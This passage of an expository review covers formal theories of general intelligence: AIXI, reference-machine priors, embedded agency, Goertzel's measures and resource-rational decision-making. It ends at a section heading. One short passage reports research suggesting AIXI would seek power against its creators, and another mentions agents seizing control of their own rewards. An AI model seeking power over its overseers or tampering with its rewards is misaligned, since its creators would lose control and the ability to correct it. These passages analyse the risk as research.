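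To cover so much, the theory leaves out how an agent works and how much computation its thinking takes. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine could be highly intelligent by their measure if it did well in enough environments. They also remark that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just for having a smaller brain.

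### Nobody can run AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable, so no amount of computing time would be enough to run it exactly. Finding K for an environment would require checking whether any shorter program also describes it. Some of those programs will still be running after a year, and there is no general method for determining whether a program will eventually produce the right output or run for ever.

Hutter responded with a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l that finish within time t. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes it as a brute-force search through all such programs at every step. According to a message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a mailing-list archive on Hutter's website, AIXItl is provably about as intelligent as any other program up to the chosen length, within constant factors. But there are more than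 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer testing a trillion a second would need tens of billions of years to choose a single action.

Other approximations are practical but much narrower. A 2011 approximation, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites, samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all. It learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man from experience alone, but it considers only a restricted class of environments.

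Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that computable agents can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. Their proof uses a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation it could meet during its first k turns. If k is large enough, later rewards hardly affect the score. Somebody would have to know AIXI's choices to fill in the table, so the proof shows that a nearly ideal finite agent exists but gives no way to build one.

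### The choice of programming language

As the toy case showed, a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine, the idealized computer that defines the language, could change the ranking of agents. But they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

They had some reason to be hopeful. Adding a translator of fixed length converts any program from one language to another, so changing the language changes K by at most a constant. This is reassuring for an agent that only predicts. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, whose work AIXI extends, devised an ideal predictor that uses the same kind of weights. When it predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, its total number of mistakes is at most a multiple of K, so a poor choice of language adds only a limited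 number of mistakes.

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such protection. A predictor sees the right answer on every turn, whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If its prior wrongly makes an action look harmful, the agent may never try it and so never discover the error.

Leike and Hutter made this precise with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any fixed routine that a program could carry out, they describe a world that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the routine but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it, a condition they call hell. Some reference machine gives this world about 99% of the weight and leaves about 1% for everything AIXI would ordinarily have expected. While AIXI keeps to the routine, both possibilities predict the same observations, so the weights never change. AIXI can therefore expect a reward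 of at most about 0.01 from departing, on a scale where the best possible result is 1. It will keep to any routine from which it expects more than 0.01, even if it could have got 0.9 by trying something else.

Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the routine gets every third digit right. AIXI would keep to the routine and score 1/3, while someone tossing a coin would score 1/2.

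In a result titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI with a bad enough reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible when measured with the original machine. They also showed that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

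AIXItl has the same weakness. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

These reference machines may be perverse, and a natural one might behave well, but nobody has found a way to say which machines are natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried letting universal machines simulate one another at random and counting those that turned up most often as simplest, but the process has no stable outcome. Another proposal is to allow only languages with short translators to and from some ordinary language. Leike and Hutter object that somebody still has to choose the ordinary language. Their figures also suggest that a disastrous language can have short translators to and from a good one. In the example above, the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary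 one, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the routine is simple.

A more promising reply is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that explores even when doing so looks bad under its prior. Its average performance approaches the best possible, whichever reference machine is used. But it has to take actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous. It might also walk into a trap, and it would then count as performing well because it could no longer do any better.

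The language therefore matters most where mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter note that an agent of this type eventually learns to act as well as possible in worlds where it can always recover and where the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken, provided it looks further and further ahead. No agent can manage that in every computable world. For example, one world might have two doors, one leading to the highest reward for ever and the other to none, while a second world has the doors the other way round. No agent can do well in both, because its first choice is permanent and comes before any evidence. Hutter accepts this limit, and writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal model, including AIXI, can always come to match an agent that knew its environment from the start.

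### Real minds and the medium scale

Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that the choice of language stops mattering only "in the large", and that real intelligence always works at a medium scale. Suppose the translator between two languages is 1,000 bits long. That is negligible for descriptions of a billion bits, but it could change which of two descriptions is shorter if they are 300 and 800 bits long. Even for a pure predictor, the guarantee would allow something like a thousand extra mistakes, which an ideal mind with unlimited time can tolerate but someone learning to cross a busy road can't.

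The choice of language is a more serious problem for Legg and Hutter's measure than Goertzel and Monroe suggest. A difference of 10 bits in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Most of the total weight belongs to the simplest environments, where a few bits make the most difference, so the effect of the choice never becomes negligible.

Goertzel and Monroe conclude that much of intelligence may lie in finding the right language for modeling the world. They regard the rest as "mathematical crunching" once an agent has a language and a measure of complexity. Goertzel's modified measure lets the theorist choose other weights, but it is no longer universal.

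Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, takes the more radical position that claims about a superintelligent program are subjective unless they include the hardware. He writes f₁ for a piece of software, f₂ for whatever interprets it and f₃ for the world in which it acts. The result is f₃(f₂(f₁)), so nobody can say how well f₁ will perform without knowing f₂. The same string of bits could play chess on one machine and crash another. Bennett calls the belief in intelligent software "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances.

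This is right about strings of bits, but it doesn't quite describe Leike and Hutter's result. The reference machine in AIXI's definition fixes what AIXI assumes about the world, and it is separate from the computer that AIXI runs on. If AIXI could run at all, it would make the same choices on any hardware that carried out its definition correctly. Their result is about priors, so it applies to a brain or a robot as much as to a program.

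Bennett's alternative treats a mind as part of its environment and describes it only by its inputs and outputs. He prefers the "weakest" policy that fits past examples, meaning the one that rules out the least. He proves that no other method learns from fewer examples on average, and offers this as an objective upper bound on intelligence. But the bound holds for a fixed "abstraction layer", the set of distinctions that a particular body can make, and it assumes that all tasks are equally likely. A body is at least a physical fact, unlike a programming language. The assumption about tasks is another prior, although Bennett defends it as the only impartial one.

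### An agent outside its own world

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but doesn't believe that the game is simulating her. Likewise, AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can alter the way it makes decisions. A real machine is part of the world, so it can overheat, run out of power or have its memory rewritten. An agent with AIXI's assumptions could not correctly represent such a change to its memory.

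Rewards raise a similar difficulty, because an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time. Legg and Hutter conceded this in 2007 and compared it to taking drugs. They suggested that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has since made part of that problem easier to study by extending AIXI to goals other than reward.

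AIXI cannot add itself to its list of possible worlds, because the list contains only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. For the same reason, it cannot correctly model another AIXI. If two such agents played a game, each would face an opponent missing from its list. Adding the opponent would not help for long, because the longer list would change how the first agent acts. The second agent's list would then be out of date, and so on without end.

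Wyeth and Hutter tested the simplest repair, which is to let AIXI predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else. They considered a very easy environment that copies each action back as the next signal. For some sequences of actions, the repaired agent never becomes reliably confident that the next signal will be a copy. The failure is partly technical, because the agent does learn every environment that involves no chance, whatever actions it takes, if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Whether this extends to environments that do involve chance is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that the agent might never choose the sequences that cause the failure, so their negative result doesn't show that it would fail in practice.

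A more successful repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The device avoids paradox by answering at random in certain cases. An AIXI with such an oracle can consider possible worlds that contain agents like itself. Some of these oracles are computable in the weak sense that a program's guesses about their answers eventually settle on the right ones. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but stress that the agent still has unlimited computing power and that it is unclear how it would handle improving itself.

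In the most thorough version, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described in 2012, the agent is just some of the bits in the computation that makes up its universe. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have gone furthest towards an ideal agent that is part of its world, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent weighs up possible universes that each contain the agent, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. They proved that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same predictor.

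This changes what the ideal agent does in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses. Standard game theory therefore recommends defecting, even against an exact copy of oneself. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it cooperates.

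They also show that a preference for simple universes leads to this kind of reasoning. Suppose one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated agents would take about 2,000 bits, but two copies take only slightly more than 1,000, because the second can be described as a repeat of the first. Universes that contain similar agents therefore get far more weight than universes that contain unrelated ones. An ideal agent will expect to meet others that think as it does, whichever reference language it uses.

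However, the language problem remains. Meulemans and colleagues proved that if their agent always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, for some reference machine and some environment it never settles on the best response, even judged by its own beliefs. They found that agents that plan further and further ahead do reach a stable pattern in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, but this requires computing power that grows without limit.

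### What the ideal implies for limited minds

The negative results also apply to limited minds, because a faster processor cannot remove an obstacle that unlimited computing power cannot. A superhuman mind in front of the two doors would be no better off than a child. More generally, wherever mistakes are permanent, its success would depend partly on its initial assumptions, and thinking harder could not make up for a bad one. Hutter's theory establishes this for minds at every level of ability, which most theories of intelligence cannot do.

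José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which people can take, draws on some of the same ideas, including Solomonoff's predictor and K. It dates from 1998, slightly before AIXI. It asks for missing letters in sequences and rates each question's complexity with a computable variant of K that also counts running time. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter report that the results for human subjects were intuitively reasonable. This suggests that the preference for short descriptions is relevant to human thinking, at least for puzzles of this kind. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) more speculatively connects AIXI, as an upper bound on problem-solving, to the hypothesis that human mental representations are programs.

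Predictions about what AIXI would do carry over less securely to finite machines. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* suggests that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. That argument depends on the agent planning far ahead to maximize reward. It does not obviously depend on infinite computing power, so it could apply to a finite machine. But we can't determine from the theory whether a given machine plans that way.

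The ideal is least helpful on how a limited mind should think. A chess player with ten seconds left who tried to examine every possible continuation would get through a tiny fraction of them and probably play worse than someone who relied on a few rules of thumb. A limited agent can therefore get worse results by imitating the ideal method. Goertzel proposes keeping the outline of AIXItl but replacing its brute-force search with shortcuts suited to the goals and environments the agent actually meets. AIXI does not specify these shortcuts, and finding them is most of the problem for a mind that is short of time.

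## Goertzel's theory: general principles joined to structures fitted to a world

Ben Goertzel's theory is largely about where a mind gets the shortcuts it needs when it can't search every possibility. Goertzel and Monroe argue that any intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles, such as a preference for simple explanations, with structures that reflect the tasks and environment it was made for. Such a system will always be better at some things than others. They call a totally general intelligence a fiction, though perhaps one that is useful to mathematicians.

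They remark that people are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in seventeen dimensions. Most people can picture turning over a cube, which has 6 faces and 8 corners, but nobody can picture its seventeen-dimensional counterpart, which has 34 faces and 131,072 corners. A mathematician can still calculate the distance between two of those corners, because Pythagoras's theorem works in any number of dimensions. General reasoning therefore works in seventeen dimensions, but slowly, without help from a spatial imagination that evolved in three.

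Goertzel thinks human intelligence evolved largely because people had to deal with others who shared their surroundings and had the same kinds of senses and movements. This would explain why people so readily learn facts, skills, episodes and sensations, which psychologists treat as separate kinds of memory. It also suggests an answer to the problem of AIXI's reference language. What counts as simple for a human mind would depend on what was useful to creatures who lived and communicated together.

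Goertzel knows Wang's theory well and interviewed him for *h+ Magazine* (listed on Wang's *Interviews* page as *On the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*). OpenCog, the software project Goertzel leads, includes a logic that gives each statement a probability and a confidence, much like the two numbers in NARS. But Goertzel thinks the mechanism itself should differ from one world to another, whereas a NARS that learned in a different world would have the same mechanism and different beliefs.

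### Scoring a mind against a particular world

In 2010 Goertzel modified Legg and Hutter's universal measure, which gives simple environments the most weight. His version, which he calls pragmatic general intelligence, lets the theorist weight environments and goals separately, for example by how often a system is likely to meet them. As Goertzel restates it in his 2021 review, the formula is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, |T|) × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over all environments μ, goals g and time intervals T

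Here π is the agent, ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal in that environment. The term τ is 1 if the interval is a sensible length for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. A minute is long enough to judge a game of noughts and crosses but not the planting of an orchard. V is the total reward the agent can expect for pursuing the goal over that interval.

Suppose the only goal is to find a hidden object, which earns a reward of 1, and there are two environments, one with three dimensions and one with seventeen. A person finds the object 90% of the time in the first and 10% in the second. A robot that works everything out from coordinates finds it 60% of the time in both. If the three-dimensional environment gets a weight of 0.99, as it might in human life, the person scores 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.892, and the robot scores 0.6. If both environments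 get equal weight, the person scores 0.5 and the robot still scores 0.6.

A second version divides the reward by Q, the resources the agent spent:

Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, |T|) × η(Q) × V(π, μ, g, T) / Q, summed over Q as well

The extra term η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units on that goal. If the person uses 10 units on every search and the robot uses 100, then with the human weights the person scores 0.0892 and the robot scores 0.006.

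Dividing success by resources can rank a crude system above a capable one. A spring-loaded arm that always grabs at the same spot might find the object one time in ten, using a tenth of a unit of resources. It would score 1, far above both the person and the robot. A superhuman mind that found the object every time but used 1,000 units would score 0.001. The measure would also put Legg and Hutter's hypothetical rat above an equally able person if the rat's smaller brain used fewer resources. Goertzel also suggests treating savings of time, memory and energy as separate objectives to balance against success. This would avoid the problem but would no longer always produce a ranking.

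He measures breadth separately, as the entropy of an agent's ability across contexts, which is zero when all the ability is in one context and highest when it is spread equally. For example, across four card and board games with equal weights and equal use of computing resources, a program that can play only chess has a breadth of 0 bits. A novice who is equally poor at all four games has the maximum breadth, 2 bits, and so does a champion who is equally good at all four. The measure therefore separates generality from skill, which Legg and Hutter's single score cannot do.

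The difficulty is choosing the weights. If each system's weights came from its own surroundings, a tapeworm could outscore a person, since a tapeworm does very well inside an intestine. To compare the two, somebody has to choose one set of weights for both. In the review, Goertzel holds that no single number or list of numbers can quantify intelligence in general, and that the formula covers only skill at achieving goals.

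### Minds that resemble their worlds

According to Goertzel's mind-world correspondence principle, if a complex system with limited resources is to show general intelligence in a complex environment, its internal dynamics must share many of the environment's high-level patterns. Goertzel and Monroe give hierarchy as an example. Our part of the universe is full of things made of smaller things, such as towns made of streets and streets made of houses, and they think this is why hierarchical processes are so prominent in the human mind and brain.

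A combination lock, adapted from an example of Herbert Simon's, shows why the match would help. The lock has nine dials with ten positions each, so there are a billion settings. If nothing happens until all nine dials are right, a thief may have to try every setting. If the dials are in three groups of three and each group clicks when it is right, the thief can solve one group at a time, in at most 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 tries. If each dial clicks when it is right, 9 × 10 = 90 tries are enough.

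A thief who treats each setting of the nine dials as an indivisible whole cannot use the clicks. To use them, a mind must represent a group of dials, keep it fixed once it is solved, and combine it with the other groups. This requires a small hierarchy that matches the lock's structure. A mind with such a hierarchy can also reuse a solved group on another lock that has the same three dials.

A different world would favour a different kind of mind. Suppose locks never clicked, and opened whenever their nine digits added up to a certain total. A mind that thought in totals would need at most 82 tries, one for each total from 0 to 81. A mind that worked on one group at a time would have no clicks to guide it, and if the total were 81, only one of the billion settings would open the lock. But a mind formed among these locks would lack the habit of looking for parts. In our world it might struggle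 to mend a bicycle, because it would not think to check the chain separately from the brakes.

A creature from a seventeen-dimensional world would have different gaps in its intuition from ours. In four or more dimensions, anyone can undo any knot in a loop of string without cutting it, so the creature would have had no reason to develop an intuition for knots. It might find a tied shoelace as hard to understand as we find a seventeen-dimensional cube. It could presumably still work out the theory of knots, as people have worked out the geometry of higher dimensions.

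Goertzel accepts that methods specialised in this way can do badly in other worlds. Clustering, which groups things by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, is useful in a world where similar things tend to behave alike. In many other computable worlds, it would waste time compared with brute-force search. He thinks such methods are probably of little interest when averaged over all computable worlds.

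The principle also allows for different structures within one mind. Goertzel's design for human-like perception uses hierarchies for sight and hearing, but it uses a densely connected network for smell, which settles into one of several stable patterns. The difference makes sense if a scene breaks down into objects, surfaces and edges while a smell has no such obvious levels.

Hierarchy is weaker evidence for the principle than it appears, partly for reasons Goertzel gives. He points out that neuroscientists know the visual system especially well because vision experiments on monkeys are relatively easy, and that engineers then built artificial neural networks with a similar layered structure. Other parts of the cortex mix hierarchy with other kinds of connection. A layered network therefore does not show that the world independently led two kinds of mind to the same structure.

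He also gives a mathematical reason why a mind could be hierarchical in any environment. Suppose a mind builds patterns by combining simpler ones, and joining three pieces takes nearly the same effort whichever two it joins first. Goertzel proves that a part of a part is then at least nearly a part of the whole, so the patterns form a rough hierarchy.

### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel argues that a system with human-like goals and limited resources needs several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. His list includes facts, skills, sensations, past episodes, goals, and a record of what deserves attention. He thinks these kinds of memory correspond to different aspects of everyday life. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is a different sort of knowledge from knowing the capital of Peru, and a method that works well for learning one works badly for the other.

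Any of these processes can run into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast to search. Cognitive synergy is the ability of the other processes to help the stuck process continue without getting stuck themselves. Each process has to detect when it lacks the information to continue, and then use information from the others.

Someone who has lost her keys may reason that they could be in any of 64 places. If all 64 seem equally likely, the entropy of her choice is 6 bits, and reasoning alone gives her nowhere to start. Then she remembers coming home with heavy shopping, and she has a habit of putting bags down in the kitchen. The memory and the habit don't contain the answer, but together they make the reasoning manageable by narrowing the search to 4 places, or 2 bits.

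In 2017 Goertzel proposed a mathematical version, which compares the effort needed to reach a result by different routes. Roughly, two processes have synergy if, when one has difficulty with a problem, it takes less effort to translate the problem into the other's terms, work on it there and translate the result back than to continue with the first process alone. If the direct route takes 1,000 units of effort, translation takes 10 each way and the other process needs 50, the detour takes 70. This only works if translation takes little effort. OpenCog therefore keeps its knowledge in one shared network, where each process can access the others' unfinished work as well as their conclusions.

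Synergy is difficult to test by building a system piece by piece. Goertzel and Monroe report an earlier argument that a set of ten processes can have strong synergy even if no five of them do. An engineer who built half the system might see almost no benefit and wrongly give up. But the theory's supporters can also use this argument to explain away any disappointing prototype by blaming the missing half.

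Language models are a problem for the claim that a capable system needs separate kinds of memory and learning. Their designers train one large network, mostly without building in such divisions, and systems based on these models have solved open problems in mathematics. Goertzel could reply that specialised processes form inside the network during training, but someone would have to find them and show that they help one another when they get stuck. He could also point out that many of these systems combine a model with other programs. A proof checker, for example, can catch a false step that the model missed. This is a clear case of one process helping another, though it is much simpler than the architecture he proposes.

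### Can anyone check the fit?

The correspondence principle would explain nothing if a mind's success in a world were the only evidence that it fitted that world. To test the principle, a researcher has to describe the world's patterns, use them to predict the mind's internal structure, and only then examine that structure.

Biologists do something similar with birds. Species that hide food and recover it months later tend to have a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory, than related species that do not. A biologist can observe whether a species hides food and measure its hippocampus without knowing how well any bird remembers. But hippocampus size is a crude property, and Goertzel's principle is about patterns of activity.

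Artificial systems allow a better experiment. A researcher could train some copies of a learning program on the clicking locks and others on the totals, then look for internal states that represent groups of dials. If both sets learned to open their locks efficiently but had the same internal organisation, that would count against the principle. If their organisation differed in the predicted way, and copies with a poorer match did worse, that would count in its favour.

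Such a test needs a stricter principle than the one Goertzel offers. His principle doesn't specify how many shared patterns count as "many", and a theorist who found no match at one level of description could try another. Goertzel gives a rough formal version in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies mappings between structures. In this version, regularities in the world should map onto regularities in the mind. But such a mapping always exists if it can discard enough detail. For example, it could send every event to a single mental state. The theory therefore has to specify in advance how much detail the mapping must preserve.

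The general part of the theory is even harder to test. Goertzel and Monroe describe thinking as a mixture of growth, in which elements combine to make new ones or call up the elements needed to make them, and diffusion, in which something spreads to neighbouring elements. They say such processes occur throughout nature, so finding them in a system would not distinguish a mind from other natural systems, such as forests.

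In the review, Goertzel argues for a more definite principle, that a mind should assume two processes are independent unless it has specific evidence of a connection, because there are more ways to be independent than to be connected in any particular way. For example, someone who sees a café and a bookshop close in the same month should not assume a common cause without further evidence. He thinks every sufficiently powerful intelligence would do well to follow this principle at least roughly. Applying it exactly would take an impossible amount of computation, so real minds need approximations suited to their nature and environment. The principle is advice about how to reason well, not a prediction about how anyone will reason, so a person who sees conspiracies everywhere doesn't refute it.

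The line between general and fitted principles is uncertain. Goertzel and Monroe suggest that probability theory, which seems like a tool for any mind in any world, reflects symmetries of the physical universe, and that minds reason with probabilities partly because they have to survive in a universe with those symmetries. Probability would then be an example of mind-world correspondence.

Goertzel defends his wider philosophy, which treats a mind as a collection of patterns, by arguing that it gives researchers useful questions to ask about any system, such as which patterns it learns most easily and how it detects patterns in itself. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but not a prediction. He also acknowledges that no theory can yet guide the design of general AI as precisely as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft.

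### What would carry over to a superhuman mind

If much of a mind's structure comes from its circumstances, a detailed theory of human thinking should apply only to minds in similar circumstances. Goertzel's review supports this for two familiar divisions, one between working memory and long-term memory and the other between perception and deliberation. His general model of a decision-making system does not require them, and he thinks they make sense for systems that pursue human goals in human surroundings with tight limits on processing. A machine that could access everything it knew at once might not need a separate working memory.

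A superhuman mind might share more with us than the general principles. If it worked in the same physical world, it would find molecules made of atoms and towns made of streets, and the correspondence principle implies that it should have hierarchical processes to deal with them. It would be less likely to share structures that reflect human bodies and social life. It might also have structures that we lack, fitted to problems that people meet only through calculation, such as finding patterns in data with thousands of dimensions.

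Synergy would probably also remain useful, because extra computing power helps little with a combinatorial explosion. If each step in a plan has ten options, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. A superhuman mind could solve by brute force many problems that require ingenuity from us, but on longer problems its processes would still get stuck and need help from one another.

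Such a mind would be much harder to predict if it could rebuild itself. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas have proposed a related idea, "open-ended intelligence". As Goertzel and Monroe describe it, the core of intelligence is a system's capacity to transform itself through its dealings with the world, so that it understands things in new ways and acquires new goals. For example, a student might learn statistics to pass an exam and end up wanting to know how epidemics spread. A score based only on her original goal would not capture most of that change.

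The notion needs a way to distinguish growth from other change. Addiction also gives people new goals and a new view of the world, but few would call it an increase in intelligence. The notion also weakens the link between a mind and the world that formed it. An observer using the correspondence principle to predict a self-modifying machine's structure would have to know where the machine began, what it had encountered since, and how it had rebuilt itself in response.

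In *Ben Goertzel* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2020), Goertzel's example of an open-ended superintelligence is the living, planet-covering ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*. Generations of scientists study the ocean without learning what it wants or whether it wants anything. Goertzel's 2010 measure could not score the ocean, because nobody would know which goals to put in the formula.

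## Resource-rational theories: one principle, different behaviour under different limits

Goertzel expects a mind with limited resources to resemble the world it works in. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a sensible way of making decisions must suit both the world and the decision-maker's limits. Later researchers developed this into the principle that a mind of any kind should do as well as possible with the time, memory and energy it has. If they are right, an insect, a person and a superhuman machine could follow the same principle and still behave very differently, because their limits differ.

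### From good enough to best possible

Economists traditionally assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are. Simon pointed out that people and firms have too little time and thinking power for this. His alternative, bounded rationality, studies how decision-makers cope with such limits. His best-known example is satisficing, which means searching only until something good enough turns up. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes a person who wants to win at least $5 and can choose one of seven gambles. If the second gamble she looks at always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, she can take it without looking at the other five.

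Somebody still has to decide what counts as good enough, and a completely different method might work better than satisficing. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a stricter standard called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better, on average, in the environments where the machine has to work. In symbols, it is

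l_opt = the program l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, E is the set of environments and V is the average value of the results.

This definition applies to whole programs instead of single actions. No program on an ordinary computer can always find the best chess move before its clock runs out. But only a finite number of programs fit in the computer's memory, and at least one of them gets the best results under tournament conditions. That program is bounded-optimal even if it often plays second-best moves. I. J. Good had suggested taking the time and effort of thinking into account in each decision. But working out how long to think about a move also takes thought, perhaps more than the move itself. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by leaving the calculation to the program's designer.

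Russell and Subramanian give an example of a machine with three methods of choosing an action. The fast method takes 2 seconds and gives results worth 0.2 on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds for 0.7. They prove that when the machine has a known deadline, the best program runs whichever method has the highest average value among those that can finish in time. The machine should therefore use the fast method if it has 4 seconds, the medium one if it has 6 and the slow one if it has 8. Someone who saw only the results might think they came from three different kinds of machine.

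Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to the brain. They call a heuristic, or rule of thumb, resource-rational if it has the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

among all the heuristics that the brain can carry out. Nobody has to do this sum in their head, because Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have already found most of the heuristics people need. Their research method, resource-rational analysis, has five steps:

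1. Describe what a mental ability is for, as a problem with an ideal solution.
2. Make assumptions about which operations the mind can carry out and what they cost.
3. Work out the best method under those assumptions.
4. Compare its predictions with data.
5. Revise the assumptions where the predictions fail, then repeat the process or stop.

Lieder and Griffiths use optimality to find hypotheses, and they don't claim that people are perfectly resource-rational. Wang's theory requires a mind to adapt to insufficient knowledge and resources but doesn't specify how well. Lieder and Griffiths add a standard, the ideal for each mind's own machinery and surroundings. Because the standard is specific to each mind, it can't be used to rank a honeybee against a chess program.

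### One formula, from habit to near-perfect choice

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, express the trade-off in a formula that mentions neither brains nor computers. Their agent starts with a prior, p₀(x), which is the probability that it would take action x without any thought. Thinking changes these probabilities to new ones, p(x), and the best choice of p(x) is the one that maximises

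Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

where both sums run over all the actions. The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the divergence from the prior, which grows as the agent moves away from its habits. β stands for the agent's resources, and the higher it is, the less a given change of habit costs. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

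An agent might have two possible actions, with utilities of 1 and 0, and a habit of taking the better one only a tenth of the time.

| β | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | about 0.23 |
| 5 | about 0.94 |
| 10 | about 0.9996 |

At β = 0 the agent acts purely from habit, and at β = 10 it hardly ever makes a mistake. The same rule applies at every value of β, with each extra unit multiplying the odds of choosing the better action by about 2.7.

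At β = 5 the agent could take the better action every time, but it does slightly better overall by taking it 94% of the time. Always taking it would bring a utility of 1, minus 0.46 for the resources used, leaving 0.54. Taking it 94% of the time brings 0.94, minus 0.39, leaving 0.55. Stronger habits take more resources to overcome. If the agent's prior on the better action were 1 in 10,000, it would take that action only about 1.5% of the time at β = 5, and 69% of the time at β = 10.

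Ortega and Braun expect the formula to apply widely because every real agent is a physical system. Recording information means changing the state of something, which takes work. They imagine a molecule moving freely around a box. Confining it to a part of the box where it would be found with probability p takes work equal to −kT ln p, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. A coin, a door or a railway train can also record information by which way it faces, though turning a train takes far more work. In each case the work is proportional to the amount of information, but the work per bit differs.

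This physical argument leaves out much of what makes thinking hard. The divergence measures how far an agent's choices move from its habits, but not how difficult it was to work out what to choose. Reading a signpost where eight roads meet and solving a hard puzzle with eight possible answers can involve the same divergence. The difference in difficulty has to go into β, so β describes an agent facing a particular task and is not a general measure of its intelligence.

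With unlimited β, the agent always takes the action it estimates has the highest utility, as AIXI does. These estimates depend on its beliefs about the world, and raising β does not correct false beliefs, so the problem Leike and Hutter found with bad priors remains.

### Tests in people

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the formula on 30 people who solved puzzles online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles. The player had to colour three central circles so that every patch had at least one circle that matched them in both colour and position. Only one of the eight possible answers was right. After 90 practice puzzles at 10 seconds each, every player attempted 285 more, with 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds for each. Players did not know in advance how long they would have, so they could not save a quicker method for the puzzles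 with less time.

With less time, people fell back on the answers they gave most often overall. The formula matched their choices with an average error of about 0.035 bits, compared with about 0.050 bits for a version without the prior. This suggests that hurried mistakes are partly habits and not just random slips. β rose roughly with the logarithm of the time available, so going from 1.25 to 2.5 seconds raised it about as much as going from 2.5 to 5. Three durations are too few to establish that this pattern continues. If it did, a thousandfold increase in speed would raise β by only about ten such steps.

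Ortega and Stocker estimated the prior and the utilities from the same choices they used to test the formula, so the close fit is less impressive than it would be for choices predicted in advance.

Lieder and Griffiths report that people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent, although it matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, found that people quickly learn to adjust how much they plan when the benefits and drawbacks of planning change.

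Resource rationality may also explain people's seemingly foolish habit of sometimes choosing the option less likely to pay out. Suppose a left button pays out 70% of the time and a right button 30%. Always pressing left would win 70% of the time, but people tend to press left on only about 70% of their turns, which wins 58% of the time. An agent that imagined a single outcome and acted on it would behave the same way. According to a calculation that Lieder and Griffiths cite, one imagined outcome is enough when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining one. The agent should imagine more outcomes when more is at stake, and people move towards always choosing the better option as the rewards rise.

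### Short lives, small brains and slow communication

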